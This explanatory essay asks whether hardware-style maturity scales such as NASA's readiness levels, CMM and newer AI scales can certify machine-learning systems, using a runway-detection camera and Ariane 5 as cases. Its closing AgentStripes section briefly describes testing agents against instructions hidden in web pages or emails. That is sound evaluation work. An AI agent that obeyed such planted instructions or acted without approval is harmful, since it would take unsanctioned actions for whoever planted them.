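# Can hardware-style maturity scales certify systems whose behaviour is learned?

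## What maturity scales, certification and learned behaviour are

A maturity scale is an ordered set of levels that ranks how far a technology, a product or a developer has progressed. The best-known scale for hardware is NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 to 9. Software buyers can use capability-maturity levels, which grade the organisations that write the code. Certification, by contrast, is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. Machine learning makes it doubtful that a high maturity level can stand in for a certificate, or for most of one, because the system's behaviour comes from data and can change when the inputs, the setting or the model changes.

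### A runway camera with a level on it

On 31 March 2021 a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing made a series of landing approaches at airports on Florida's Atlantic coast. Daedalean, a Swiss company, had built a system that finds the runway in the camera image and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the ideal descent path. The company invited two staff members of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, aboard to watch. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system performed well in eighteen approaches over two flights.

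The system also failed in several ways. At Vero Beach, an airport absent from the training data, it gave good guidance on two of four approaches to one runway and none on the other two, because a parallel runway had come into view first. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. When the pilot deliberately turned hard, it lost the runway for a few seconds. On the last landing, in low light, it found no runway, and the FAA pilots said that in the evening they could see a runway the system did not detect.

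Suppose the company finishes the product, repeats the flights and offers the result to a regulator with "TRL 8" on the cover. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, level 8 means that the actual system is complete and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration. The regulator would learn that a final version exists, that someone tested it for its intended environment, and that the documented results agreed with the predictions. She would not learn from the label which runways or lighting conditions the tests covered, how often the system mistook something else for a runway, how much harm a wrong reading could do, or whether next year's update would behave the same way. She might find some of this information in the test reports.

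No regulator faces quite this choice for airliners yet. Airbus began researching camera-based landing in 2018 and describes its current application as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification" (Airbus, 2026).

### Four kinds of level

Part of the trouble is the word "level", which engineers use for at least four different things.

- Readiness levels record what someone has demonstrated, and in what surroundings. TRL 8 is an example.
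- Capability-maturity levels grade how disciplined a developer's process is. A software firm at level 3 of the five-level Capability Maturity Model Integration scale follows standard ways of working across its projects, whatever it happens to be building.
- Assurance levels fix how much evidence a developer must supply, according to how harmful a failure would be. Aviation's level C applies where a failure could reduce the safety margin and add to the pilot's workload.
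- Autonomy levels describe how much a system does without a person. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, puts AI that assists a person at Level 1 and AI that may operate with little or no human intervention at Level 3.

One product can have several kinds of level at once. Avionics News (2023) described Daedalean's system as level C for assurance and Level 1 for AI. The letter reflects the damage a failure could do, and the number reflects how the system and the pilot share the work.

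The levels can also change separately. Balduzzi and colleagues consider using the same system either to advise a pilot through a cockpit display or to steer a fully autonomous aircraft through its autopilot. The camera, the neural network and the record of test flights could be identical in both cases. But the second use raises the autonomy level from 1 to 2 or 3, and the developer must provide more evidence because a wrong position now reaches the controls with no pilot to catch it.

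A higher number is not always better, either. Going from Level 1 to Level 3 in autonomy is a reason to ask for more proof, whereas a rise from TRL 3 to TRL 8 is progress. A company that advertises "Level 3 AI" hasn't said how well the product works.

### The parts of a certificate

An authority issues a certificate after an assessment against set requirements. European aviation law distinguishes this from a declaration, which a company or person makes on its own responsibility. A readiness level that a developer assigns to its own product is closer to a declaration. An official's presence at a trial does not make that level a certificate. The report on the Florida flights, for example, carries an FAA notice that the document is not FAA policy and that the US government does not endorse products. The requirements for learned components are also unfinished. In September, Ryan (2026) reported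 in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI rules.

The decision covers a particular version. Under the European rules in EASA's *Airworthiness and environmental protection* (2018), the design of an aircraft product needs a type certificate, and changes to that design need certification too. In the Florida flights, the aircraft carried a slower processor than the company planned for the final system, and the developers had switched off the component that flags unfamiliar images because they had not finished it. Strictly, the results apply only to the version that flew, which the company did not intend as its product.

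The decision also covers a particular use, since similar cameras can do quite different jobs. In a Heathrow trial that Computer Weekly covered, software watched arriving aircraft through ground cameras and told the air traffic controller when each had cleared the runway. The controller then decided whether the next one could land. An error there might put two aircraft on one runway, whereas an error in Daedalean's system would put one aircraft in the wrong place. Evidence that a model recognises runways well is relevant to both uses, but it isn't enough on its own for either.

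Next come the operating conditions, the declared range of inputs, environments, users and tasks for which the approval holds. Aviation calls this the operational design domain. Daedalean's list includes:

- a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway;
- a descent angle of 2.5 to 8 degrees;
- visibility of at least 4 kilometres, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon;
- a hard-surfaced runway with clearly visible markings.

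Such a list determines whether a failure counts against the system. The missed runway on the last landing does not count, because the light was well outside the limits. The failure involving the river with two bridges is harder to excuse, because the system searches for runways throughout the flight.

Developers can make the list of conditions as narrow as they like, which makes the evidence easier to collect but the approval less useful. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) limits a runway detector to clear daylight, distinctive markings, a runway in full view, and positions from which the aircraft could be approaching only one runway. In *LARD 2.0*, a collection of runway images for training and testing such detectors, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) point out that their first version covered only airports with a single runway, while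 airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

Finally, a certificate lasts either until a fixed date or until the authority suspends or withdraws it. In both cases it applies to the design the authority assessed, so the holder needs a way to tell whether the system in service still matches that design.

### How data fixes a model's behaviour

Behaviour is learned when a system acquires it from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer, as in conventional software. In machine learning, a developer chooses a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an optimisation procedure sets them using the examples. A neural network usually has millions of parameters, and as Balduzzi and colleagues note, nobody can inspect or understand them one by one the way a reviewer can read source code.

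The examples are the training data, and each one pairs an input with the right answer. For one of Daedalean's two networks, the input is a picture of 128 by 128 pixels and the answer is six numbers that describe the runway's geometry in it. Write $x_i$ for a picture, $y_i$ for its right answer, $\hat f_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$, and $m$ for a measure of how far the model's answer lies from the right one. Training searches for parameters that make the average error over the $n$ examples small:

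$$E_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(\hat f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

A small $E_{\text{in}}$ proves little by itself, because a model could memorise its examples and fail on everything else. What a regulator cares about is the expected error over all the inputs that the system could meet in its operating conditions:

$$E_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\big[m\big(\hat f_\theta(x),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

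Here $f(x)$ is the true answer, and $\mathcal{X}$ is the distribution of inputs, meaning which pictures turn up and how often. Developers can't calculate $E_{\text{out}}$ directly because nobody has all the pictures, so they estimate it with a test set, a batch of examples they keep out of training.

Keeping test data separate from training takes some care. Developers usually train several candidate models and compare them on a separate validation set. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that repeated comparison amounts to training on that set as well, so they reserve the test set for the chosen model. Also, if photographs of the same runway are in both the training data and the test set, a good score may only show that the model has memorised the runway. Bougacha and colleagues therefore divide their data by airport, using about half the airports for training and the rest for testing.

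Statistical learning theory gives this procedure some mathematical backing. A typical result has the form

$$P\big(E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}} < \varepsilon\big) > 1-\delta$$

This means that, with probability above $1-\delta$, the error on unseen inputs exceeds the training error by less than $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training data grow. The guarantee depends on $\mathcal{X}$, because it assumes that the training examples are a fair sample from the distribution the system will meet in use. If the distribution in use is different, which engineers call distribution shift, the inequality no longer bounds the error there.

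A model is released when its developer puts it into service. Before that, the model usually moves from the computers that trained it to the hardware that will run it, and engineers may shrink it by deleting parameters or storing them with fewer digits. The released model can therefore differ slightly from the tested one, which is why Balduzzi and colleagues call for a second round of checks after the move. Daedalean's network is a frozen model, meaning that its parameters stay fixed after release and it does not learn in flight.

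### How behaviour can change after release

A frozen model can still behave unexpectedly, most simply when it receives new inputs, because its behaviour depends on its inputs as well as its parameters. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors of identical design on pictures from different sources. The detector trained only on pictures from X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on other X-Plane pictures but poorly on pictures from the four other sources, which included satellite maps and a rival simulator. Its parameters did not change between tests. All the pictures showed daylight and good weather, so the difference between sources would not have appeared in a list of conditions that covered only those two.

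A change of users doesn't change the parameters either, but new users bring other inputs and may trust the output more or less than the test pilots did. In Florida, the hard turns caused trouble because the onboard computer could search the image for a runway only once every 1.4 seconds. A cautious pilot might never have found that weakness.

A new prompt or tool matters mostly for large language models, which learn from text and reply in text. A prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, and it often includes standing instructions from the company that offers the product. A tool is an outside program the model can operate, such as a web search or a payment system. A company can rewrite the instructions or connect a tool in an afternoon without changing the model's parameters. Once connected to a payment system, a model that could only suggest a payment can make one. Daedalean's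 system has no prompt, but it depends on a database of runway widths. On one approach the stored width was slightly off, so the system underestimated both its distance from the runway and its height, even though the network had not changed.

Retraining does change the parameters. The developer trains the model again, typically on more or newer data, and gets a new model under the old name. Another experiment by Bougacha and colleagues illustrates the effect. They trained two detectors with the same settings, one on runways inside the declared approach limits and the other on those plus runways just outside them. Of 8,178 runways just outside the limits, the first found 4,632 and the second 7,808. But on runways inside the limits, the second scored 0.63 against the first's 0.70 on a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers attributed the drop to the extra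 detections, which the measure treats as false alarms. Which detector is better depends on whether the pilot wants to be alerted to those runways, and a regulator who had approved the first would have good reason to reassess the second.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of data, such as pictures from one airport with unusual markings. It changes the model's parameters or, in some methods, leaves them untouched and adds a small set of new ones. Either way, the result is a different model. A few systems keep learning while in service, so their parameters have no final version to test.

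An inspector has to detect these changes in different ways. Retraining and fine-tuning change the model's file, which she can compare with the approved copy. A new prompt or tool leaves that file intact, so she will notice it only if the certificate counts prompts and tools as part of the approved version. New inputs and different users change nothing in the product, so she has to watch how people use it.

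## Technology readiness levels record what was shown and where

In 1974 a NASA researcher drew up a seven-level scale for judging how far a new technology had developed. NASA did not formally define the levels until 1989, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) describes how the scale was meant only to give a common vocabulary to researchers and mission planners, who disagreed about when a technology was proven. NASA published a nine-level version in 1995. The US Department of Defense began requiring it for new procurement in 2001, and oil companies, aircraft makers and others also adopted it. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces how the scale then became a tool of innovation policy in the European Union.

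### The nine levels

A technology readiness level records how complete the technology was when someone tested it and where the test took place. The table illustrates the levels with terrain relative navigation, a camera system that helps a Mars lander find its position by matching pictures of the ground to pictures taken from orbit. The example comes from NASA's *Technology Readiness Assessment Best Practices Guide* (Kimmel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2020).

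| Test environment | Level | What someone has shown | Mars landing camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Basic principles | 1989: a study explores pinpoint landing |
| None | 2 | A concept for using them | 2004: engineers set out the concept and its benefits |
| Analysis or laboratory | 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | 2005: studies match descent pictures to orbital ones |
| Laboratory | 4 | A rough working model | 2007: the algorithms process data recorded on a rocket flight |
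| Relevant | 5 | A more realistic component | 2013: prototype hardware runs fast enough in the laboratory |
| Relevant | 6 | A high-fidelity prototype of a system or subsystem | 2015: the prototype works in real time on a helicopter |
| Operational | 7 | A prototype working in the actual setting | 2015: the prototype guides a rocket to two pinpoint landings |
| Qualification tests | 8 | The final product, qualified for its setting | 2020: the Mars 2020 version passes its tests |
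| Real mission | 9 | The final product, operating successfully | 2021: the rover lands on Mars |

A "relevant" environment reproduces only the conditions that put the new technology at risk, usually in a ground facility. For the mirrors of an infrared telescope, that could mean testing metre-wide samples at 30 kelvin, the telescope's operating temperature.

A higher level can require a less realistic test. Level 7 requires a prototype in the actual operational environment, such as space, but at level 8 engineers can qualify the final product in simulated conditions. Most NASA projects skip level 7 and go from 6 to 8, so a level 8 spacecraft may never have left the ground. Assessors also have some latitude; for example, NASA credited the Mars camera with level 7 for landings on Earth.

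The numbering also differs between scales. In its *Technology readiness level (TRL) guidelines* (2017), ECSS, a joint standards body of Europe's space agencies and space industry, compares NASA's 1995 scale with the 2013 international standard that European space projects use. The standard added a new level 5 for scaled-down models, so NASA's level 5 became 6 and its level 6 became 7. It dropped NASA's level 7, a prototype demonstrated in space. A European engineer who reports TRL 6 may therefore mean roughly what an American colleague calls TRL 5.

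### How NASA assigns a level

NASA describes its procedure in the 2020 guide and in NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook. It comes down to five steps:

1. The developer and the customer agree on what the technology must do and in what environment.
2. The assessors break the system into subsystems and components, and pick out the new technology.
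3. For each part, they ask what units someone has built, at what scale, and where those units were when they worked. They want evidence such as test reports.
4. They give the whole system the level of its lowest part, which NASA calls the "weakest link" approach.
5. They go lower still if the parts have never worked together. How much lower is a matter for senior engineers' judgement.

From level 4 to level 7, the assessors also check the test results against predictions engineers made beforehand. If the technology behaved unexpectedly, they ask whether anyone found the cause.

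Daedalean's runway camera shows how severe the lowest-part rule can be. If its unfinished component for flagging unfamiliar images had worked only on a laboratory bench, that component and therefore the whole product would be at level 4, despite the flights in Florida.

### What follows from a "performance history"

NASA calls a TRL, at its most basic, a description of the "performance history" of a system or part. An accurate history can still leave most of a certifier's questions unanswered.

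A system can reach level 9 on a very short operating record. The Mars camera reached it after one landing. A landing system that failed half the time would have an even chance of reaching level 9 on its first mission. The definition of level 9 sets no required number of successes or tolerable failure rate, although ECSS lets assessors note how long a system has been operating.

A readiness level also depends on the environment in which the technology will be used. Kimmel and colleagues give the example of a technology that has worked in low Earth orbit. It is at level 9 for a mission to observe the Earth, but the same hardware may be at level 4 for a mission to land on Venus. ECSS concludes more generally that a level applies to a given item, at a given time, in a defined environment, and is not intrinsic to the technology. "TRL 9" is therefore incomplete without the name of a mission.

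Like aviation's assurance levels, the ECSS categories for critical space software depend on the harm a failure could do and are independent of TRLs. When a project reuses software, a module at TRL 6 that was built for a less critical category needs re-engineering before it can do a more critical job, however well it has performed so far.

### The heritage rule

Engineers like to reuse equipment that has already flown, which they call heritage equipment. Under NASA's heritage rule, if both the architecture around the equipment and its environment have changed, its level drops to 5, "at least initially". Assessors can raise the level to 6 or 7 if further analysis shows that the new environment or architecture is close enough to the old one, but NASA says the most important point is that the equipment "is no longer at TRL 9".

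In the handbook's flowchart, part of which Olechowski and colleagues reproduce, an identical unit falls from 9 to 5 if its configuration is different, even when the environment is the same. The word "and" might suggest that both must change before equipment loses its 9.

European assessors might assign a different level. ECSS puts an unmodified product at level 6 if its earlier qualification tests were milder than those the new project requires, or just different. A separate table for mature technology in a new environment sets a maximum of level 4 when even the conditions that matter for its critical functions have changed. Modifying the design invalidates the old assessment, and the product has no level until it is reassessed. Adaptable software modules lose their level if their source code changes, but not if only their settings change.

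### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, was practically the same as Ariane 4's, including its software.

The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to that software. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion failed. The unit shut down a fraction of a second after its backup, which ran the same software. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart. The routine did nothing useful on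 Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it because Ariane 4 needed it.

The project left the real unit out of its full-system simulations, partly because it regarded the unit as already qualified. The heritage rule directly counters that kind of reasoning. The unit would have been at level 9 on Ariane 4, but the new launcher and trajectory would have dropped it to level 5, and the project would have had to justify anything higher. A good test was possible, since the software failed in the same way when investigators fed the actual trajectory into a simulation after the accident.

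But the route back up from level 5 has the same weakness. In the NASA Goddard Space Flight Center process that Kimmel and colleagues include as an example, a flight-proven component gets level 7 if nobody expects the difference in environment to affect it. Ariane's engineers expected no such effect. They had protected some of the software's conversions against oversized numbers but left this one unprotected because they believed the value would stay within limits. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. An assessor who compared only temperatures and vibration might have called the two environments similar. The heritage rule would have removed the level 9 rating, but someone would still have had to work out that horizontal velocity was the difference that mattered.

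### A tool for planning

NASA makes its final readiness assessment just before the preliminary design review, the meeting that decides whether a project can go on to detailed design. New technology should have reached level 6 by then. At that level, according to Kimmel and colleagues, it is about as risky as any new design that uses standard engineering. The assessment can hardly approve the final product, which doesn't exist yet.

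The guide has a questionnaire for each level from 1 to 7 but none for 8 and 9, because the flight project's own reviews cover those levels. One of these reviews is a certification of flight readiness. Level 8 therefore follows from a decision that the mission is ready for launch, so using the level to justify that decision would be circular.

ECSS states even more explicitly that European projects stop using TRLs in phases C and D, which cover detailed design, production and testing. Managers then track the remaining concerns in a list of critical items. Commercial satellite projects are an exception, since they buy mostly proven equipment and check at a later qualification review that everything has reached at least level 7. Olechowski and colleagues also found that safety-critical industries increasingly use TRLs to qualify technology, with independent consultants and accreditors playing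 a larger role.

Olechowski and colleagues cite some evidence that the levels work for planning. In a study of 62 US defence programmes, those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. Programmes with less mature technologies averaged 32% growth in development costs and 20 months of delay. However, the programmes with more mature technologies may have been easier, and another study that Olechowski and colleagues cite found no significant link between holding a formal assessment and how well a programme did. Finishing on time and on budget also does not show that a product is safe.

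GAO set a stricter threshold than NASA, preferring level 7 before product development begins. It also acknowledges that an assessment identifies risks, such as gaps in the performance data, but does not measure or remove a project's risk.

### Why levels do not average

The numbers from 1 to 9 are ranks. Level 6 is above level 5, but the definitions don't make the step from 5 to 6 equal to the step from 8 to 9, or make level 6 twice as mature as level 3. Arithmetic on the levels is therefore unreliable.

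If system A has parts at levels 9 and 3, and system B has parts at levels 6 and 5, A has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. Renaming levels 3, 5, 6 and 9 as 1, 6, 7 and 8 keeps the parts in the same order but gives B the higher average, 6.5 against 4.5.

| Numbering | System A | System B | Higher average | Higher lowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 and 3, average 6 | 6 and 5, average 5.5 | A | B |
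| Renamed | 8 and 1, average 4.5 | 7 and 6, average 6.5 | B | B |
| International standard | 9 and 3, average 6 | 7 and 6, average 6.5 | B | B |

The last row shows that this can happen outside a made-up example. If the original numbers are on NASA's 1995 scale, converting them to the international standard reverses the ranking, even though neither system has changed.

The lowest-part rule avoids the problem. For any renaming $f$ that keeps the order,

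$$\min\big(f(a), f(b)\big) = f\big(\min(a,b)\big)$$

so B comes out ahead under every numbering. The price is that one minor part can hide the state of everything else. An engineering manager at BP described to Olechowski and colleagues how new outlet valves at level 3 put an entire blowout preventer, the safety device on top of an oil well, at level 3. A quick test of the valves in a pressure chamber would have brought them to level 5.

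Managers want a number that reflects the whole system, and in 2006 a laboratory at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed the system readiness level. Its users grade every connection between parts on a separate nine-level scale of integration readiness. They then combine those grades with the parts' TRLs by matrix multiplication and averaging to get a value between 0 and 1. Both operations assume that the distances between levels are meaningful. Hernando Jimenez and Dimitri Mavris, whose criticism Olechowski and colleagues summarise, object to the averaging and to the assumption that a part's readiness is independent of its integration. They would instead include integration in each TRL's description. Engineers at John Deere tried the calculation on a real project and gave it up: "We started working on the math and it didn't work."

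GAO views the method more favourably and reports that several development programmes have used it successfully. That is plausible for tracking a single project, because if some parts move up and none move down, the composite rises regardless of the numbers assigned to the levels. But the choice of numbers can change which of two projects scores higher, or whether a project reaches a pass mark.

### What users find difficult

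*Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020) draws on 19 interviews at seven organisations (NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google), followed by a survey of practitioners. From the interviews, it identifies 15 difficulties, grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the assessment.

Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users*, give the survey results in detail. Each respondent saw 15 sets of five difficulties and picked the most and the least critical in each set. A difficulty appeared five times, so its score could run from −5 to 5. Among the 113 people who completed every question, the highest average scores were:

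- 1.83 for integrating parts into a working system;
- 1.47 for the maturity of the interfaces between parts;
- 1.30 for changes to a proven system or its environment;
- 0.88 for the lack of a measure of overall maturity.

All four concern the system as a whole. The sample was small and self-selected, and 61% of the wider group of 167 usable responses came from aerospace or defence, so the exact scores deserve little weight. But the order at the top was stable when the researchers split the sample in different ways.

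The heritage rule covers the third item, and NASA staff were unsure how to apply the rule. One asked whether replacing a single component lowers a level 9 vehicle to that component's level. Under the lowest-part rule it does, but Olechowski and colleagues found no consensus on this.

Subjectivity ranked only ninth, and respondents were sharply divided on it. A BP executive doubted that three colleagues on one project would give all the equipment the same levels, and an engineering manager at John Deere said that the people who favour a technology give it the highest ratings. Auditors took this problem more seriously than users did. Beauchamp and Frerking explain in *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (2023) that GAO criticised NASA's assessments as too subjective, and that NASA produced its 2020 guide partly in response. They concede that technologists overestimated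 readiness, that flight projects were too cautious, and that practice varied between NASA's centres.

The guide offers clearer definitions, worked examples and a fixed procedure. It also addresses the users' main complaint by requiring assessors to decide the level of integration at which a test must take place. GAO wants assessment team members to sign statements of independence, while NASA encourages independent review but still lets a project assess itself. The interviews and the survey predate both guides, so they cannot show whether the new advice has made assessments more consistent.

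NASA removed the readiness levels for software from its guide. Beauchamp and Frerking note that the levels had never been standard among software developers. The experts GAO consulted also said that standalone software is harder to assess because it has no physical properties to observe, whereas engineers can judge software inside a device by watching the device work.

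## Capability-maturity scales grade the developer's process

Capability-maturity levels go back to November 1986, when the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began developing a method for the US government to judge its software contractors. Watts Humphrey had arrived from IBM that year with a set of quality-management stages that his colleagues there had adapted to software. The institute developed them into the Capability Maturity Model (CMM).

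### Five levels of discipline

Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, describe five levels:

| Level | Name | How the organisation works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Teams improvise, and success depends on individuals | Nothing |
| 2 | Repeatable | Teams can repeat earlier successes on similar projects | Project planning, control of requirements and versions |
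| 3 | Defined | Every project adapts one documented standard process | Training, peer review of work |
| 4 | Managed | Managers measure the process and the products, and keep both within numerical limits | Quantitative control of process and quality |
| 5 | Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to keep improving the process | Defect prevention, controlled changes to the process |

Levels 2 to 5 contain 18 "key process areas", such as peer reviews, and each area has its own goals. An organisation reaches a level when it meets all the goals for that level and the levels below it. Paulk and colleagues expected the move from level 1 to level 2 to take several years, and each later move to take about two years.

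A trained team appraises an organisation, either to help it find its own weaknesses or to help a buyer compare contractors. In both cases the team examines how people work: whether projects have realistic plans, whether colleagues review each other's code, and whether these habits would survive the departure of the people who introduced them. Buyers were not supposed to rely on the level itself. Curtis explains in *A Mature View of the CMM* that the institute trained evaluators to compare bidders by their particular strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring levels.

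Because the level applies to an organisation or one of its divisions, a level 5 division could sell a payroll system and an autopilot under the same rating. Paulk and colleagues distinguish between the results an organisation can expect from its process and the results a given project achieves. They warn that a project may fall short of the organisation's usual standard if it involves a radically new application or technology, because the staff are still learning. A conventional software firm's first machine learning product could easily be such a project.

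Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) replaced the CMM in 2002. The Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1* (2001) covers systems engineering as well as software, and has the motto "Improving processes for better products".

### From a disciplined process to fewer defects

Paulk and colleagues argue that, as an organisation matures, its projects come closer to their targets, vary less around them, and can aim for better ones. Peer reviews catch mistakes while they are easy to fix, and at level 5 engineers look for the cause of each kind of defect so that it doesn't recur. In 1993 this was partly a forecast, because so few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 that the institute defined those levels largely by analogy with other industries.

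Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, later compared 34 projects from Motorola's government electronics division. Three were at level 1, and they give no defect rate for those. They counted a mistake as a defect if it escaped the stage of development in which it was made, and adjusted for program size by converting code into equivalent lines of assembly language.

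| Level | Projects | Defects per million equivalent lines | Productivity (level 2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 890 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 411 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 205 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 9 | 126 | 2.8 |

By this measure, a typical program of 100,000 source lines would have about 445 defects at level 2 and 63 at level 5. That is a large improvement, but each project assessed its own level, many projects were unfinished, and Motorola was running other quality programmes at the same time. The counts cover defects that arose during development and do not show how many reached customers or how much harm they did.

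Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter provide stronger evidence in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* They analysed 7,545 defects in a single inventory system of 7.7 million lines, whose developer rose from level 1 to level 5 over twenty years while building it. Teams from outside the development site appraised the levels, and the developer and the customer checked each other's defect records. The researchers called a defect severe if it crashed the system or stopped one of its functions from working.

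For an otherwise average project, each additional level lowered the probability that a defect found during development was severe by about 2.7 percentage points. The effect was stronger for defects that users found after release, with a coefficient more than five times as large. Earlier research had linked higher levels to fewer defects overall. For example, *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) found higher quality at higher levels across 30 products from one firm.

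The inventory study followed one system at one company, which rules out many differences between firms as explanations but not changes over time. Later projects probably had better tools and more experienced staff as well as a higher maturity level. The study also reports its results as shares, so a certifier could not derive a failure rate from them. About 60% of the defects were severe across the whole period.

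A higher maturity level helped more with large or complex software, but less when the requirements were ambiguous. This matters for machine learning, which developers often use because they cannot write the requirements down in full. Nobody has a complete definition of what a runway looks like in a camera image, so Daedalean trained its system on pictures.

### Bach's objections and Curtis's reply

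The CMM had critics before most of this evidence existed. James Bach, who worked on software processes at Borland, a maker of packaged software, argued in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994) that the success stories could support other methods equally well, because nobody had compared the CMM with an alternative under controlled conditions. He also noted that the model would put Microsoft, Apple and Borland at level 1, along with any failed start-up. A government auditor had told him that IBM scored well, yet IBM had made "a real mess" of an air traffic control project for the FAA.

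Curtis, who had helped write the model, replied that most personal-computer software firms of the early 1980s had disappeared, and that the survivors were notorious for late and defective products. One large company's licence made customers agree to use its software at their "sole risk". On the FAA project, he said IBM officials had admitted bypassing many of their standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule.

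Curtis's account defends the CMM as a way of improving software, but it makes the level less useful as a certificate. An appraisal covers an organisation's normal practice, and he says the air traffic project departed from it. An authority that relied on IBM's level would have been relying on a process the project had partly abandoned.

Bach also complained of "level envy", in which companies pursue a higher level instead of better work. Curtis largely agreed. He had heard executives promise "Level 5 by 1995!", and he said that staff in a follow-up assessment give prepared answers because everyone involved wants the next level. He also conceded that no controlled experiment existed, and joked that few companies would volunteer for the control group.

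When Bach republished the essay in 2019, he wrote that "not a shred of actual evidence" had supported the CMM. The studies of the inventory system and the 30 products make that claim hard to defend. His point about alternatives is easier to defend, because neither study compared the CMM with a different method of improvement.

### Process scales reach machine learning

Carmakers appraise their suppliers with a similar model called Automotive SPICE. Version 4.0, published in 2023, added machine-learning processes that cover a model's requirements, architecture, training, testing and data management. Assessors rate each process separately, on a scale from incomplete to innovating. A high rating for model testing means that the supplier plans its tests well, carries them out and can trace the results back to requirements. The rating does not measure how well the model performed, which can only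 be learned from the test results.

The ML Test Score, which Eric Breck and colleagues at Google published in 2017, comes closer to grading the product. It lists 28 tests of whether a machine learning system is ready for use, in four sections covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. One test is whether the model works well on every important subset of the data, and another is whether the team can quickly return to an earlier version. A team gets half a point for a test it performs by hand and a full point for one it has automated. The final score is the lowest of the four section scores.

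Each section has seven tests, and the final score is the lowest section score. A team that automates every test in the other three sections but performs only one monitoring test, by hand, scores 0.5, even though its section scores add up to 21.5 out of 28. Like NASA's lowest-part rule, this prevents a team from making up for poor monitoring with excellent data checks. But a team earns points for its testing habits, and the evidence is an interview with the team, so two models with very different error rates could earn the same score.

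Several newer scales concern AI agents, which are language models that plan tasks and carry them out with tools. Most grade the company that uses the agents. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reviewed some of these scales and concluded that they measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them.

### AgentStripes

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), from the Bengaluru company Algen.AI, is an exception. It proposes a scale that grades one released version of one agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". The scale covers 40 capabilities in 12 areas. For example, each run must have a limit, actions with real-world effects should wait for a person's approval, and the published files must not contain passwords.

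Assessors rate each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and separately record how they know. A rating that rests on documentation gets a credit of 0.5, one that rests on code usually gets 0.7, and one that the assessor has confirmed by testing the agent gets 1. Write $r_i$ for the rating of capability $i$, $e_i$ for the credit, and $w_i$ for a weight from 1 to 3 that reflects how much harm a weakness could do. The score is

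$$S = 100\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_i}{3}\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Every 12.5 points earn one stripe, but a release that misses one of the following requirements stays below that level whatever its score:

| Stripes | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | People can tell what the agent does, run it and understand its tools, and its secrets have basic protection |
| 2 | The main safeguards are adequate as shipped |
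| 3–4 | The developer's own runs demonstrate the safety behaviours |
| 5–6 | A public test suite or the assessor's own tests demonstrate them |
| 7 | Testers independent of both the developer and the assessor demonstrate them |

The demonstrations are fairly demanding. To show that an agent does not obey instructions hidden in web pages or emails, for instance, someone must try at least twenty such attacks at least five times each, and no attempt may trigger a consequential action.

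Assessors record ratings and evidence separately, but the score multiplies them, which can produce odd rankings. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation ($\frac{3}{3}\times 0.5 = 0.50$) scores slightly higher than an adequate one that assessors can find in the code ($\frac{2}{3}\times 0.7 \approx 0.47$). Naik and colleagues therefore publish the ratings and the evidence alongside the score.

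They tried the scale on 30 public repositories of agents written in Python. Three instances of Anthropic's Claude model judged each one from a selection of its code and documentation. Nobody demonstrated the safety behaviours in qualifying runs, so no release could get more than two stripes. Eighteen received a definite level, with 17 getting one stripe and one getting two stripes. The most common shortfalls were running generated code without isolating it from the host computer and acting without approval.

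The judges could not determine the level of the other 12 releases. In each case, the material they needed was in the release but missing from the selection they were shown. That selection had a size limit and contained a median of 11 files per repository, while the agents' folders held a median of about 134 text files.

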